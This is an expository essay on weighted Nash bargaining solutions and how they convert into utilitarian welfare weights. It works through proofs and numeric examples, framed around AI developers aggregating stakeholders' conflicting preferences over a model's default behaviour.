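# Weighted Nash Bargaining and Utilitarian Weights for Aggregating Stakeholder Preferences

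## Utilities, feasible agreements and disagreement payoffs

When people who want different things must live with one decision, any rule for combining their preferences has to settle how much each person counts. Economists have studied two such rules closely. A weighted utilitarian rule multiplies each person's utility by a weight, adds the results and picks the option with the largest total. The weighted Nash bargaining solution, which generalizes a 1950 proposal by the mathematician John Nash, multiplies together what each person gains over having no agreement and picks the option with the largest product. The two rules can select the same option, and the bargaining solution then implies a set of weights for the utilitarian sum. Whether these weights are well defined, whether they predict what people would agree to, and whether they are fair are separate questions.

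Developers of AI models meet this problem whenever they choose a default behaviour. In OpenAI's survey *Collective alignment* (2025), about 1,000 people in 19 countries ranked rival answers to contested prompts. OpenAI concluded that for some of their disagreements "no single default will satisfy everyone". *CoVal* (Hitzig, Gordon and colleagues, 2026) released the criteria that these participants wrote and rated. One prompt asked whether a universal basic income would help the US economy. The average rating was positive both for the criterion that the model present arguments on both sides and for the criterion that it take a clear, one-sided stance instead of giving a balanced summary.

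Suppose that group A wants a verdict on such questions, group B wants a balanced summary, and the developer will ship one model with one policy. If the groups cannot agree, the model refuses to answer. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), developers do use refusal this way, and they also aim for the median view in some sample of people or personalize the system to each user. Personalization would settle this dispute, but the bargaining problem remains wherever everyone has to share the policy.

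### What a utility number measures

Both rules take utilities as input. The standard kind, from John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern's *Theory of Games and Economic Behavior* (1944), measures preferences through choices between gambles. For example, a member of group A might like the verdict best, the balanced summary next and a refusal least. We assign the verdict a utility of 1 and the refusal a utility of 0, then offer her either the summary for certain or a lottery that yields the verdict with probability p and a refusal otherwise. Her utility for the summary is the p at which she is indifferent between the two, say 0.6.

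Nash (1950), in *The Bargaining Problem*, listed the conditions her preferences must meet for this to work. She can compare any two lotteries, and her comparisons are transitive. If an option ranks between a better one and a worse one, some lottery over those two is as good as that option. Replacing a prize in a lottery with an equally good one doesn't change the lottery's rank. Her utility for a lottery is then the probability-weighted average of the utilities of its prizes.

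Her choices don't determine the 0 or the 1. The numbers 20, 80 and 120 for refusal, summary and verdict describe the same preferences, because au + b predicts the same choices as u for any positive a and any b. Differences within her own scale are meaningful, as Harsanyi explains in *Interpersonal Utility Comparisons* (2008). The step from refusal to summary (0.6) is larger than the step from summary to verdict (0.4), which means she prefers the summary to a coin flip between refusal and verdict. No similar test compares the size of her steps with someone else's.

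That gap matters when utilities are added across people. If a member of group B assigns 1 to the summary, 0.3 to the verdict and 0 to a refusal, the summary has the higher total, 1.6 to 1.3. Multiplying the first person's utilities by three still represents her preferences, but it gives the verdict the higher total, 3.3 to 2.8. Adding a constant to her utilities would not change the ranking, because it raises every total equally. Ranking options by summed utility therefore requires a common unit across people, but not a common zero.

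Harsanyi thought people could find such a unit, if imperfectly. He imagined a single function that takes a person's circumstances and psychological make-up and returns that person's utility. Our estimates of that function are poor and we will make mistakes, but in his view a comparison can be meaningful even if it might be wrong. He thought economists had exaggerated the difficulty of comparing ordinary pleasures and calamities, but he allowed that it might be insurmountable for something like esoteric abstract art, where an outsider may be unable to tell great enjoyment from self-deception. Disagreements over how a model should discuss politics seem closer to the art example. An older objection, from Kenneth Arrow and John Rawls, is that utilities of this kind reflect attitudes to gambling, which have no moral significance. Harsanyi rejected this objection, but a developer who adds such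 utilities together has to decide whether he was right.

Many practical scoring methods assume a common unit without argument. Participants in *CoVal* rated each criterion from −10 to 10. To score an answer, Hitzig and colleagues averaged the ratings of each criterion it met, multiplied each average by the fourth root of the number of raters, and summed the results. Averaging treats one participant's 7 as equal to another's, but their use of the same scale with fixed endpoints is not evidence that they care equally. Hitzig and colleagues present the score as one possible method among others.

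### The feasible set, the frontier and the disagreement point

Each policy the developer could ship can be plotted as a point on a graph, with group A's utility on one axis and group B's on the other. (Giving a group a single utility assumes that its members have already settled on one set of preferences over lotteries.) The *feasible set* consists of these points and those produced by lotteries over policies. The developer could run such a lottery literally, for example by having the model give a verdict in a random 30% of conversations and a summary in the rest. Because a lottery's utility is the probability-weighted average of its outcomes' utilities, mixing two policies in different proportions traces the line segment between their points. The feasible set contains the segment between any two of its points, which is what it means for a set to be convex.

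Allowing lotteries can change which agreement maximises the product of the players' payoffs. *Normative Disagreement as a Challenge for Cooperative AI* (Stastny, Lyzhov and colleagues, 2021) describes a game in which two players receive either 4 and 1 or 2 and 2 if they coordinate, and nothing if they don't. The first outcome has the larger sum, while the second is better for the worse-off player. Both have a product of 4, but a fair coin flip between them has expected payoffs of 3 and 1.5, which gives a product of 4.5.

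The *Pareto frontier* consists of the feasible points at which neither group can do better without the other doing worse. The *disagreement point* consists of each group's disagreement payoff, the utility it gets if the groups reach no agreement. Here, that is its utility from a model that refuses. A group's *gain* is its utility under an agreement minus its disagreement payoff.

In a stylized version of the dispute, let x be group A's utility and y group B's, and let the feasible set be all points with x and y at least zero and x² + y² at most 100. The frontier is then a quarter-circle of radius 10. Group A's ideal policy is at (10, 0), group B's is at (0, 10), and refusal is at (0, 0). A coin toss between the two ideal policies gives expected utilities of (5, 5), well inside the frontier. A good compromise reaches about (7.07, 7.07), and each group is indifferent between that compromise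 and a 70.7% chance of its own ideal policy with refusal otherwise.

The *weighted utilitarian rule* picks the feasible point that maximizes

w₁u₁ + w₂u₂ + … + wₙuₙ

where uᵢ is the utility of party i and wᵢ is its *welfare weight*. Harsanyi supplied the best-known argument for this form in a theorem of 1955. On the quarter-circle, equal weights select (7.07, 7.07), and doubling group A's weight relative to group B's moves the choice to about (8.94, 4.47). A welfare weight does two jobs at once. It converts one party's units into another's, and it expresses how much that party ought to count, and nothing in the formula separates the two.

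### Nash's axioms

Nash found a way to choose a point without comparing anyone's units. He considered two rational people who know each other's preferences and are equally skilled at bargaining, and he looked for a rule that meets four conditions:

- Pareto optimality: the parties never settle on a point if another feasible point is better for both, so the rule wastes nothing.
- Symmetry: if the two parties could trade places without altering the feasible set or the disagreement point, they gain equally, which for Nash expressed their equal skill.
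- Invariance to rescaling: a change in the zero or unit of someone's utility leaves the chosen policy as it was, so that arbitrary numbers have no influence.
- Independence of irrelevant alternatives: if some options disappear and the chosen one remains, the parties still choose it, which keeps choices from larger and smaller sets consistent.

The only rule that satisfies all four of Nash's axioms maximizes the product of the two parties' gains, (u₁ − d₁)(u₂ − d₂), where u₁ and u₂ are their utilities from the agreement and d₁ and d₂ are their disagreement payoffs.

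To prove this, we can set both disagreement payoffs to zero and choose units so that the point with the largest product becomes (1, 1). No feasible point can then have utilities that sum to more than 2. If one did, the straight line from (1, 1) to it would also be feasible, and a point a little way along that line would have a product above 1. The whole feasible set therefore fits inside a large square that has one side on the line u₁ + u₂ = 2 and is symmetric between the parties. If every point of that square were feasible, Pareto optimality and symmetry would select (1, 1). Removing the infeasible points leaves (1, 1) available, so by independence it remains the choice.

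Nash illustrated the rule with two people, Bill and Jack, who barter without money. Bill starts with a book, a whip, a ball, a bat and a box, and Jack with a pen, a toy, a knife and a hat. The product of their gains is largest when Bill hands over everything except the box and receives everything except the hat. Bill gains 12 and Jack gains 5, for a product of 60. Maximizing the sum of gains would instead leave the ball with Bill, who values it at 2 against Jack's 1. The gains would then be 14 and 4, with a higher total (18 against 17) but a lower product (56). If all of Jack's utilities are multiplied by 2.5, the sum rule also gives Jack the ball, and the two rules agree. The product rule's choice does not change, because every trade's product is multiplied by the same factor. De Clippel (2009) stresses the underlying point that the Nash solution depends only on people's preferences over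 lotteries, not on the numbers used to represent them.

Of the four conditions, Pareto optimality is the least troublesome. Roth (1977), in *Individual Rationality and Nash's Solution to the Bargaining Problem*, showed that one can replace it with the requirement that both parties do better than the status quo and still obtain the same solution. Critics have mostly objected to independence. On the quarter-circle, the Nash solution is (7.07, 7.07). Suppose a new law shifts the balance of power against group B by forbidding every policy worth more than 7.07 to it. The old solution is still available, so the rule still selects it, giving group B the most it can now get and group A 71% of its best. *Weak independence of irrelevant alternatives* (2025) identifies this insensitivity to shifts in power as the standard objection. A rival solution by Ehud Kalai and Meir Smorodinsky gives both parties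 the same fraction of their best attainable gain, which would move the outcome to about (8.16, 5.77).

The importance of this objection depends on how the solution is used. Independence looks doubtful as a prediction of how people actually bargain. It has a practical advantage for a developer choosing a policy, because nobody can change the outcome by having unchosen options removed. Nash described the solution both as what each person should expect to get and as a fair bargain. His theorem shows that the four conditions determine exactly one point, but it doesn't establish that either description is correct.

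### Unequal exponents

Symmetry is the natural condition to drop when the parties differ in ways that the feasible set does not record, such as the number of people they speak for. Kalai (1977), in *Nonsymmetric Nash solutions and replications of 2-person bargaining*, characterized the two-person solutions that satisfy all the other axioms. They form the family now known as *weighted Nash solutions*. For any number of parties, each member of the family maximizes

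(u₁ − d₁)^α₁ × (u₂ − d₂)^α₂ × … × (uₙ − dₙ)^αₙ

where the *bargaining exponents* α₁ to αₙ are positive and sum to one. Equal exponents give back Nash's original solution.

*The Coarse Nash Bargaining Solutions* (Nakada and Nakamura, 2025) shows why the exponents appear, for any number of parties, by replacing each gain with its logarithm. Multiplying someone's utility by a constant then adds a constant to the logarithm of that person's gain, so a ranking of outcomes that ignores units must also ignore such shifts. Combined with consistency across feasible sets, efficiency and continuity, this requirement leaves only a weighted sum of logarithms, which ranks outcomes the same way as the weighted product. Equal treatment of the parties would make the coefficients equal. Without it, the axioms don't determine the coefficients, so any particular exponents have to be justified on other grounds.

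One possible reason for unequal exponents is that the groups differ in size. Kalai showed that unequal exponents can be derived from equal ones by replicating the bargainers. If group A consists of three identical people and group B of one, and all four bargain as equals, the product of their gains contains A's gain three times and B's once. Maximizing this product is the same as giving the groups exponents of 3/4 and 1/4.

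On the quarter-circle x² + y² = 100, with disagreement payoffs of (0, 0), the weighted Nash solution splits the 100 between x² and y² in proportion to the exponents. Exponents of 0.64 and 0.36 give x² = 64 and y² = 36, so the solution is (8, 6).

These exponents are easy to mistake for welfare weights, since both are numbers assigned to a party and the literature calls both "weights". Nakada and Nakamura use the word for exponents. Matveenko, in *Bargaining Powers, a Surface of Weights*, calls the exponents bargaining powers and reserves "weights" for the numbers that multiply utilities. If 0.64 and 0.36 are used as multipliers in a weighted sum on the quarter-circle, the maximum lies near (8.7, 4.9), where group B gets over one point less than at (8, 6).

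A change of units affects welfare weights but not bargaining exponents. Suppose group A's utility is recorded on a scale from 0 to 100 instead of 0 to 10. The exponents stay at 0.64 and 0.36, and the bargain selects the same policy. For a weighted sum to keep selecting the same policy, however, group A's welfare weight has to fall to a tenth of its former size relative to group B's. The game theorist Lloyd Shapley, on whose work Matveenko builds, therefore treated welfare weights as exchange rates between the parties' utilities.

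## How a weighted Nash product converts into a weighted sum

Bargaining exponents have no units and welfare weights do, so converting one into the other requires a number in each party's own units. The party's gain supplies it. If the weighted Nash solution gives party i a gain of gᵢ, the same outcome also maximizes a weighted sum of utilities with the welfare weights

wᵢ = αᵢ / gᵢ

where αᵢ is party i's bargaining exponent. Only the ratios between welfare weights affect the choice, so we can scale them to add up to one. Recording a party's utility in smaller units lowers its welfare weight because its gain becomes a larger number while its exponent stays the same.

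Conversely, an outcome that maximizes a weighted sum and gives everyone a positive gain is the weighted Nash solution for exponents proportional to welfare weight times gain. Matveenko proves a version of this equivalence for smooth, curved frontiers by comparing the conditions for each maximum. The proof below assumes only that the feasible set is convex, and one direction holds even without convexity.

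### From the product to the sum

Suppose the feasible set is convex and has at least one point where everyone gains, and let u* be the weighted Nash solution. Every gain at u* is positive, since a single zero would make the product zero. We want to show that no other feasible point v has a larger weighted sum than u*, even if v leaves somebody worse off than no agreement would.

1. Consider a lottery that yields v with probability t and u* otherwise. It is feasible because the set is convex. Party i's gain from it is gᵢ + t(vᵢ − uᵢ*), which stays positive as long as t is small.
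2. The logarithm of the weighted product at this lottery is L(t) = Σ αᵢ ln(gᵢ + t(vᵢ − uᵢ*)).
3. Since u* has the largest product of all, L can't rise as t moves up from zero. Its slope at t = 0 is therefore zero or negative, which means Σ αᵢ(vᵢ − uᵢ*)/gᵢ ≤ 0.
4. Writing wᵢ for αᵢ/gᵢ and rearranging gives Σ wᵢvᵢ ≤ Σ wᵢuᵢ*.

The division by the gain comes from the logarithm. One extra unit of utility raises the logarithm of a gain of 2 by about a half and that of a gain of 10 by about a tenth. Near the solution, the product rule therefore gives an extra unit less weight the more its recipient already gains.

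### From the sum to the product

Now start from a point u* that maximizes Σ wᵢuᵢ for some positive weights, and suppose that it gives each party a positive gain gᵢ. Define the exponents as

αᵢ = wᵢgᵢ / (w₁g₁ + … + wₙgₙ)

so that each party's exponent is its share of the total weighted gain. Let hᵢ be the gains at some other feasible point where everyone gains. The logarithm of its weighted product exceeds that of u* by Σ αᵢ ln(hᵢ/gᵢ), and we want to show that this number is negative. For any positive z, ln z is at most z − 1, and the two are equal only at z = 1. Hence

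Σ αᵢ ln(hᵢ/gᵢ) < Σ αᵢ(hᵢ/gᵢ − 1) = Σ wᵢ(hᵢ − gᵢ) / Σ wᵢgᵢ ≤ 0.

The last step holds because hᵢ − gᵢ is the difference between party i's utilities at the two points, and u* has the largest weighted sum. So u* has a larger product than any other feasible point. This half of the argument does not use lotteries or convexity.

The conversion relies on the condition that everyone gains, and a weighted sum can easily violate that condition. On the quarter-circle from the running example, x² + y² = 100, the weighted sum with welfare weights of 0.7 for group A and 0.3 for group B is largest at about (9.19, 3.94). If group B would get 6 without an agreement, this outcome leaves it worse off than having no agreement. No choice of exponents reproduces that outcome, because the Nash product is maximized only over agreements that leave nobody worse off than the disagreement point.

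Every point on the Pareto frontier of a convex set maximizes some weighted sum, so by this equivalence nearly any efficient agreement is a weighted Nash solution for some exponents, however the parties reached it. Suppose that group A controls the process and leaves group B a token concession, with utilities of about (9.9, 1.41) compared with (0, 0) for refusal. That outcome is the weighted Nash solution for exponents of 0.98 and 0.02. Finding weights for an outcome is therefore no evidence that the outcome is fair or that the parties would have agreed to it. That evidence has to come from an independent reason for the exponents and the disagreement point.

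### The running example

With refusal at (0, 0) and equal exponents, the quarter-circle gives (7.07, 7.07). Both gains are 7.07, so the welfare weights are equal too.

Suppose instead that if the groups fail to agree, the model replies with a bare list of sources, which is worth 6 to group B and nothing to group A. The disagreement point is now (0, 6), and the Nash solution maximizes x(y − 6). With equal exponents, the conversion formula gives (y − 6)/x as the ratio of A's welfare weight to B's. On a circle, the point that maximizes a weighted sum has coordinates in the same ratio as the weights, so the weight ratio also equals x/y. Setting the two equal gives x² = y(y − 6), and substituting 100 − y² for x² gives y² − 3y − 50 = 0. The solution is y ≈ 8.73 and x ≈ 4.88.

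| Disagreement point | Exponents (A, B) | Nash solution | Gains (A, B) | Welfare weights (A, B) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | 0.50, 0.50 | (7.07, 7.07) | 7.07, 7.07 | 0.50, 0.50 |
| (0, 6) | 0.50, 0.50 | (4.88, 8.73) | 4.88, 2.73 | 0.36, 0.64 |
| (0, 0) | 0.64, 0.36 | (8, 6) | 8, 6 | 0.57, 0.43 |

Group B's better fallback moves the outcome in its favour and raises its welfare weight from 0.50 to 0.64, although its exponent hasn't changed. Someone who saw only the weights might think that the developer had decided to count B's members for nearly twice as much as A's. In fact the parties bargained as equals, and B's weight is high because B has little to gain from agreeing. (By the same formula, a party with a very large impasse cost gets a weight close to zero.)

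In the last row, group A has both the larger exponent and the larger gain. These have partly offsetting effects on its welfare weight, so the exponents differ by a factor of almost 1.8 but the welfare weights by a factor of only 1.33.

Matveenko gives a geometric way to check such results. The line tangent to the frontier at the solution meets the axes, which run through the disagreement point, at two points. The solution is the average of these points, weighted by the exponents. At (8, 6), the tangent meets the axes at (12.5, 0) and (0, 16.67), and 0.64 × 12.5 = 8 and 0.36 × 16.67 = 6. With equal exponents, the solution is the midpoint of the segment between them. For three parties with equal exponents, it is the point where the medians of a triangle meet.

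### Where the two rules come apart

The formula for the welfare weights contains the gains at the solution, so nobody can calculate the weights before knowing the outcome. Matveenko studied an iterative procedure for finding them. It starts from a point on the frontier and finds the weights for which that point maximizes the weighted sum. It then moves to the frontier point where those weights make the parties' weighted gains equal, and repeats. On frontiers of the form δxᵖ + (1 − δ)yᵖ = C, the procedure converges to the Nash solution from a nearby start if p lies between 1 and 2. The quarter-circle has p = 2, on the boundary of that range, and there the procedure alternates between two points. From (8, 6) it finds weights in the ratio 4 to 3, which lead to (6, 8), where the weights of 3 to 4 lead back to (8, 6).

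A developer doesn't need the search, because the logarithm of the product is concave and standard optimization methods can maximize it directly. The welfare weights are then a by-product of the bargaining solution, and they only guarantee that the weighted sum and the product of gains agree on the best option. With the disagreement point at (0, 6), the weights 0.36 and 0.64 rank group B's ideal policy, (0, 10), above a compromise at (3, 7). The product of gains ranks them the other way, because B's ideal gives group A no gain. If the best policy were unavailable, the two rules could pick different replacements.

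The difference is clearest when the frontier is a straight line. Suppose no compromise policy is any good, so the developer can only choose the percentage of conversations in which the model gives a verdict rather than a summary. Each group's utility is the percentage of conversations that get the response it prefers, and a refusal is worth zero to both, so the groups are dividing 100 units. With exponents of 0.6 and 0.4, the Nash product is largest at a 60/40 split. The conversion formula then gives welfare weights of 0.6/60 and 0.4/40, which are equal.

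But an equally weighted sum is the same for every division, including 100/0. The 60/40 split maximizes it, as the theorem requires, but so does every other point on the frontier. If group A's weight is even slightly larger, maximizing the sum gives A everything. No welfare weights single out 60/40, and since every pair of positive exponents converts to the same equal weights here, the exponents can't be recovered from the weights. A weighted sum of expected utilities can never rank a lottery above every one of its prizes, and theorists disagree about whether a rational group may do so.

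A slight bulge in the frontier gives the weighted sum a unique maximum, but a small error in the weights can still move that maximum a long way. On the frontier x¹·¹ + y¹·¹ = 100¹·¹, an even compromise gives each group about 53, compared with 50 on a straight frontier. If the developer overestimates group A's welfare weight relative to B's by 10%, the maximum of the weighted sum moves from (53, 53) to about (76, 29). The same 10% error in the ratio of the exponents moves the Nash solution only to about (56, 51). On the quarter-circle, the weighted sum is much less sensitive, and a 10% error in relative weight changes the ratio of payoffs by 10%. How accurately a developer needs to know the welfare weights therefore depends on the shape of the frontier, which the developer also has to estimate.

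Corners cause the opposite problem, because many different weights select the same point. Suppose the frontier runs straight from (0, 1) to (1, 0.7) and then drops vertically to (1, 0). With equal exponents and a disagreement point of (0, 0), the Nash solution is the corner at (1, 0.7), and the formula gives welfare weights of 0.41 and 0.59. But any weight above about 0.23 for the first party selects the same corner, as does any exponent above 0.3 for that party. Someone inferring weights from an actual agreement at such a corner could therefore only narrow them to a range, even if they knew the frontier.

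The step from product to sum fails when the feasible set isn't convex. For example, a developer that refuses to randomize might have three policies, worth (10, 0), (0, 10) and (4, 4) to two groups. The product of gains selects the compromise, but no weighted sum does. If the weights add up to one, the compromise always scores 4, while the ideal policy of whichever group has at least half the weight scores at least 5. The proof fails at its first step, which used a lottery between the solution and its rival. The step from sum to product still holds, so without lotteries a weighted product can select every outcome that benefits everyone and that a positively weighted sum can select, as well as some compromises that no weighted sum selects.

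### Units in which utilitarians and egalitarians agree

Each party's welfare weight times its gain equals its exponent, so when the exponents are equal, the weighted gains are equal too. If we use the welfare weights to rescale each party's utility, the Nash outcome maximizes the sum of the gains, so a utilitarian would choose it. In these units everyone also gains the same amount, and the smallest gain can't be any larger, because raising every party above that amount would require a sum greater than the maximum. An egalitarian who wants the worst-off party to do as well as possible would therefore choose the same outcome.

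In the example with the disagreement point at (0, 6), converting to the new units means dividing group A's gains by 4.88 and group B's by 2.73. Each group then gains 1 at the Nash outcome, and no feasible agreement gives a total gain above 2.

Lloyd Shapley came to this result by asking what role comparisons between people play in bargaining. Negotiators sometimes compare utilities to find the agreement with the greatest total benefit, and sometimes to decide whether the benefits are fairly shared. In *Utility Comparison and the Theory of Games* (1967, printed in 1969), Shapley proposed that an outcome is acceptable only if some scaling of the parties' utilities makes it both efficient and equitable. Matveenko credits Menahem Yaari with recasting these criteria in 1981 as utilitarian and egalitarian. For bargaining problems, the outcome that meets both criteria is the Nash solution with equal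 exponents. This follows from the backward conversion, because if an outcome maximizes the weighted sum and everyone's weighted gain is the same, the exponents must be equal.

Shapley used the same idea to extend his theory of dividing the gains from cooperation to cases where people can't pay each other. As Robert Aumann describes the method, one picks comparison weights, treats the weighted utilities as if people could transfer them like money, calculates the fair division, and checks whether that division is feasible without transfers. For two parties, the fair division is an equal split of the total gain. In the example with a fallback of (0, 6), equal weights fail this check. The largest total gain is about 8.14, so each group should gain 4.07, but that would put group B at 10.07, and no policy gives it more than 10. With weights of 0.36 and 0.64, the equal split is exactly the Nash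 outcome, so the check succeeds.

*Utilitarianism Meets Egalitarianism* (Garrabrant, 2022) starts from a thought experiment in which you choose for a group without knowing which member you are. A utilitarian in that position maximizes the average of everyone's utility, weighted by the probability of being each person. An egalitarian maximizes the utility of the worst-off person. Both need a scale for each person's utility. The utilitarian also needs the probabilities, and the egalitarian also needs a zero point for each person. Garrabrant thought we have some idea of how to find the probabilities and zero points, but admitted he had no way to find the scales. He proposed choosing the scales so that the utilitarian and the egalitarian recommend the same action. Given the probabilities and zero points, such scales exist, and the recommended action is the Nash outcome with the probabilities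 as exponents.

The weighted version allows unequal exponents and splits each party's welfare weight into two factors: the exponent, which sets how much the party counts, and one divided by the party's gain, which converts its units into common units. In Matveenko's theorem, the utilitarian weight is likewise the product of a party's bargaining power and its egalitarian weight.

The uniqueness claim has a gap, which Garrabrant acknowledged after a reader's question. With three people, many outcomes can pass if the egalitarian criterion considers only the minimum. In his example, person A can get at most 1, while B and C bargain separately over a quarter-circle. If A's scale is small enough, A is the worst off almost regardless of what B and C receive, so the criterion doesn't determine how B and C divide their share. Requiring everyone to have the same rescaled gain restores uniqueness.

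I would not read much of an ethical argument into the coincidence. Shapley himself calls interpersonal comparison a "nonbasic, derivative concept" in theories of bargaining in *Utility comparison and the theory of games* (1988 reprint).

 

The units for comparing the parties' utilities are derived from the Nash solution, not supplied beforehand. If a policy barely matters to group B, the rescaling inflates B's units until its small gain counts as much as A's large one. This protects the rule against what Garrabrant calls utility monsters, people who would otherwise dominate the decision because they claim intense feelings or are almost impossible to please. It also means the rule can't account for real differences in how much the parties care. A utilitarian who believes, with Harsanyi, that people's utilities have a real common unit has no reason to accept units chosen to make the Nash and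 utilitarian principles agree.

### Which of the two it lies closer to

Once the units are fixed in advance, the utilitarian, egalitarian and Nash choices usually differ. For two parties with equal exponents, the Nash choice lies on the frontier between the other two. Suppose group A gains more than group B at the Nash choice. The conversion formula then gives A the smaller welfare weight. The utilitarian choice weights the groups equally, and raising A's weight to equal B's moves the choice further in A's favour. The egalitarian choice equalises gains, so it is better for B than the Nash choice. With a fallback of (0, 6), the egalitarian choice is about (3.40, 9.40), the Nash choice is (4.88, 8.73), and the utilitarian choice is (7.07, 7.07).

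Rachmilevitch (2014), in *The Nash solution is more utilitarian than egalitarian*, argued that this compromise leans utilitarian. Whenever the Nash and egalitarian choices coincide, the utilitarian choice coincides with them too. But at a corner of the frontier, the Nash and utilitarian choices can coincide while the egalitarian choice differs. In his example, both are at the corner (1, 0.7), while equal payoffs would be about 0.77 each. (The paper gives 0.75 each, which lies just inside the frontier, but the conclusion stands.) On smooth, curved frontiers, all three choices coincide whenever the Nash and utilitarian choices do, so the asymmetry depends entirely on corners.

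For problems in which both parties' utilities run from 0 to 1, Rachmilevitch also defined a halfway rule that maximizes the average of the sum and the smaller payoff. He proved that the Nash solution always lies between the halfway point and the utilitarian one. This result is weaker than the paper's title suggests. When the frontier's steepness at the egalitarian point is between 1/2 and 2, the halfway rule picks that point, so the theorem shows only that the Nash solution lies between the egalitarian and utilitarian points. Rachmilevitch showed that this is also true of every rule that maximizes (xᵖ + yᵖ)^(1/p) with p at most 1, a family that includes the Nash product as the limiting case where p approaches zero.

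His result for unequal parties is more useful here. Suppose a party's importance, say 0.6 against 0.4, serves both as its weight in a utilitarian sum and as its share of the payoffs under a weighted egalitarian rule. The only rule that does not depend on the units of utility and always lies between the utilitarian and egalitarian choices is the Nash solution with exponents proportional to the squares of the importances, about 0.69 and 0.31. The squares arise because, in the backward conversion, an exponent is a weight times a gain, and each party's importance enters both. A developer who wants each group's exponent to match its share of the population should therefore not also make the target gains proportional to population.

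Rachmilevitch (2023) reached a more even conclusion. When two people divide a pie of size 1, the ratio of marginal utility to utility is the same for both at the Nash division. If this ratio is below 1, the outcome is closer to the utilitarian choice, and if it is above 1, the outcome is closer to the egalitarian one. The midpoint between the two balances utility against marginal utility. If the two people's utilities are their shares raised to the powers a and b, where a and b are different numbers between 0 and 1, the ratio is a + b. But marginal utility depends on the unit used to measure the pie. Measuring the same pie as 100 units divides the ratio by 100, so the conclusion depends on the convention that the whole pie counts as 1.

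With three or more parties, the Nash solution need not even lie between the utilitarian and egalitarian solutions. Rachmilevitch's counterexample has three people who value a pie at rates of 10, 5 and 1. The utilitarian choice gives the whole pie to the first person, so the second gets nothing. Equalizing payoffs gives everyone about 0.77. The Nash solution gives each person a third of the pie, which is worth 1.67 to the second person, more than under either of the other rules. *Egalitarianism, utilitarianism, and the Nash bargaining solution* reports a similar divide between two-person and larger problems. It considers the condition that if either the total or the smallest payoff falls when new options appear, the other must rise. Together with standard axioms, this condition singles out the Nash solution for two people, but no rule satisfies them all for three or more. Shapley's coincidence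 holds for any number of parties, because the conversion formula supplies units that make the equal-exponent Nash outcome both utilitarian and egalitarian.

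## Welfare weights from impasse costs

The exact conversion formula divides each party's exponent by its gain at the solution, so in general the welfare weights can't be known before the bargain is solved. They can be approximated in advance if failing to agree would be far worse for every party than any agreement under discussion. Suppose a party prefers its least favourite policy to no agreement by 1,000 units, and its favourite policy to its least favourite by at most 10. Its gain is then between 1,000 and 1,010 whichever policy is chosen, so dividing its exponent by 1,000 gives close to the right weight.

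The 1,000 is the party's *impasse cost*, the amount it loses, in its own utility units, if the parties reach no agreement instead of some reference agreement. If the reference agreement were the Nash solution, the impasse cost would equal the party's gain and the weights would be exact. When an impasse is bad enough, every possible reference agreement gives nearly the same impasse cost, so we can pick one without knowing the solution.

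This applies to the running example only if the fallback is worse than refusal. Suppose the developer withdraws the model altogether if the groups fail to agree, so both groups also lose its other uses. Refusing the contested questions is then one of the policies they could agree on, and it can serve as the reference agreement, still at (0, 0). If the model is withdrawn, group A loses t units and group B loses 2t units, so the disagreement point is (−t, −2t).

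### The limit of a very costly impasse

Forgó and Szidarovszky (2003), in *On the relation between the Nash bargaining solution and the weighting method*, worked out what happens as impasse costs grow. They kept the feasible set fixed and set each party i's disagreement payoff to −t·rᵢ, where the positive numbers rᵢ give the parties' relative impasse costs and t sets their overall size. As t goes to infinity, the Nash solution with equal exponents approaches an outcome that maximizes the weighted sum of utilities with weights 1/rᵢ.

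We can derive the result, for any exponents, by expanding the logarithm of the weighted product:

1. Party i's gain is uᵢ + trᵢ, which equals trᵢ(1 + uᵢ/(trᵢ)).
2. The logarithm of the weighted product is therefore Σ αᵢ ln(trᵢ) + Σ αᵢ ln(1 + uᵢ/(trᵢ)). The first sum is the same for every agreement, so only the second affects the choice.
3. For small z, ln(1 + z) is close to z − z²/2. When t is large, the second sum is close to

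(1/t) Σ (αᵢ/rᵢ)uᵢ − (1/(2t²)) Σ αᵢ(uᵢ/rᵢ)²

with an error of order 1/t³. As t grows, the first term outweighs the second, and any agreement with a smaller value of Σ (αᵢ/rᵢ)uᵢ eventually has a smaller product too. The limiting welfare weight is thus the exponent divided by the impasse cost:

wᵢ = αᵢ / rᵢ

With equal exponents and r = (1, 2), group A's weight is twice group B's. On the quarter-circle, the Nash solution moves towards the maximum of that sum as follows, with weight ratios from the exact formula.

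| Impasse costs (A, B) | Nash solution | A's welfare weight relative to B's |
|---|---|---|
| 0, 0 | (7.07, 7.07) | 1.00 |
| 10, 20 | (8.17, 5.76) | 1.42 |
| 100, 200 | (8.83, 4.69) | 1.88 |
| 1,000, 2,000 | (8.93, 4.50) | 1.99 |
| Limit | (8.94, 4.47) | 2.00 |

### Ties

When several points tie for the largest weighted sum, the second-order term determines which one the Nash solution approaches. Let u be the Nash solution for some large t, and let v be the tied point with the smallest value of Σ αᵢ(uᵢ/rᵢ)². The product is at least as large at u as at v, but the weighted sum is no larger, so u's sum of squares can exceed v's by at most an amount of order 1/t. In the limit it can't exceed v's. Only one tied point has the smallest sum of squares, because the tied points form a convex set, so the limit is v. Forgó and Szidarovszky likewise characterize the limit as the unique minimum of a convex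 programming problem.

All tied points have the same average of uᵢ/rᵢ, weighted by the exponents, so the one with the smallest average square also has the smallest variance. The limit is therefore the tied point where the parties' payoffs above the reference agreement, each divided by that party's impasse cost, are as equal as possible.

For example, suppose again that the groups are dividing 100 conversations, with exponents of 0.6 and 0.4 and impasse costs in the ratio 3 to 2. The welfare weights are then equal, so every division has the same weighted sum. The tie-break selects 60/40, where 60/3 and 40/2 are both 20.

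This is also the only place where the choice of reference agreement affects the limit. Changing the reference shifts the zero points of the utilities, which adds a constant to the weighted sum but can change which tied point has the most equal payoffs.

### How costly an impasse has to be

At any finite impasse cost, a party's exact weight is its exponent divided by the sum of its impasse cost and its payoff above the reference agreement. The approximate weight leaves out the payoff. If each party's payoff is between zero and 5% of its impasse cost, the ratio of any two approximate weights is within about 5% of the exact ratio. The errors partly cancel when these percentages are similar across parties. With impasse costs of 100 and 200 on the quarter-circle, the approximate ratio is 2, about 6% above the exact ratio of 1.88.

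The approximation can be badly wrong when the differences between agreements are not small compared with the impasse costs. In the earlier case, the model falls back on a bare list of sources, worth 0 to group A and 6 to group B. With the even compromise at (7.07, 7.07) as the reference agreement, the impasse costs are 7.07 for group A and 1.07 for group B, which would give group B 87% of the total weight. The weighted sum is then largest at about (1.50, 9.89), far from the Nash solution at (4.88, 8.73).

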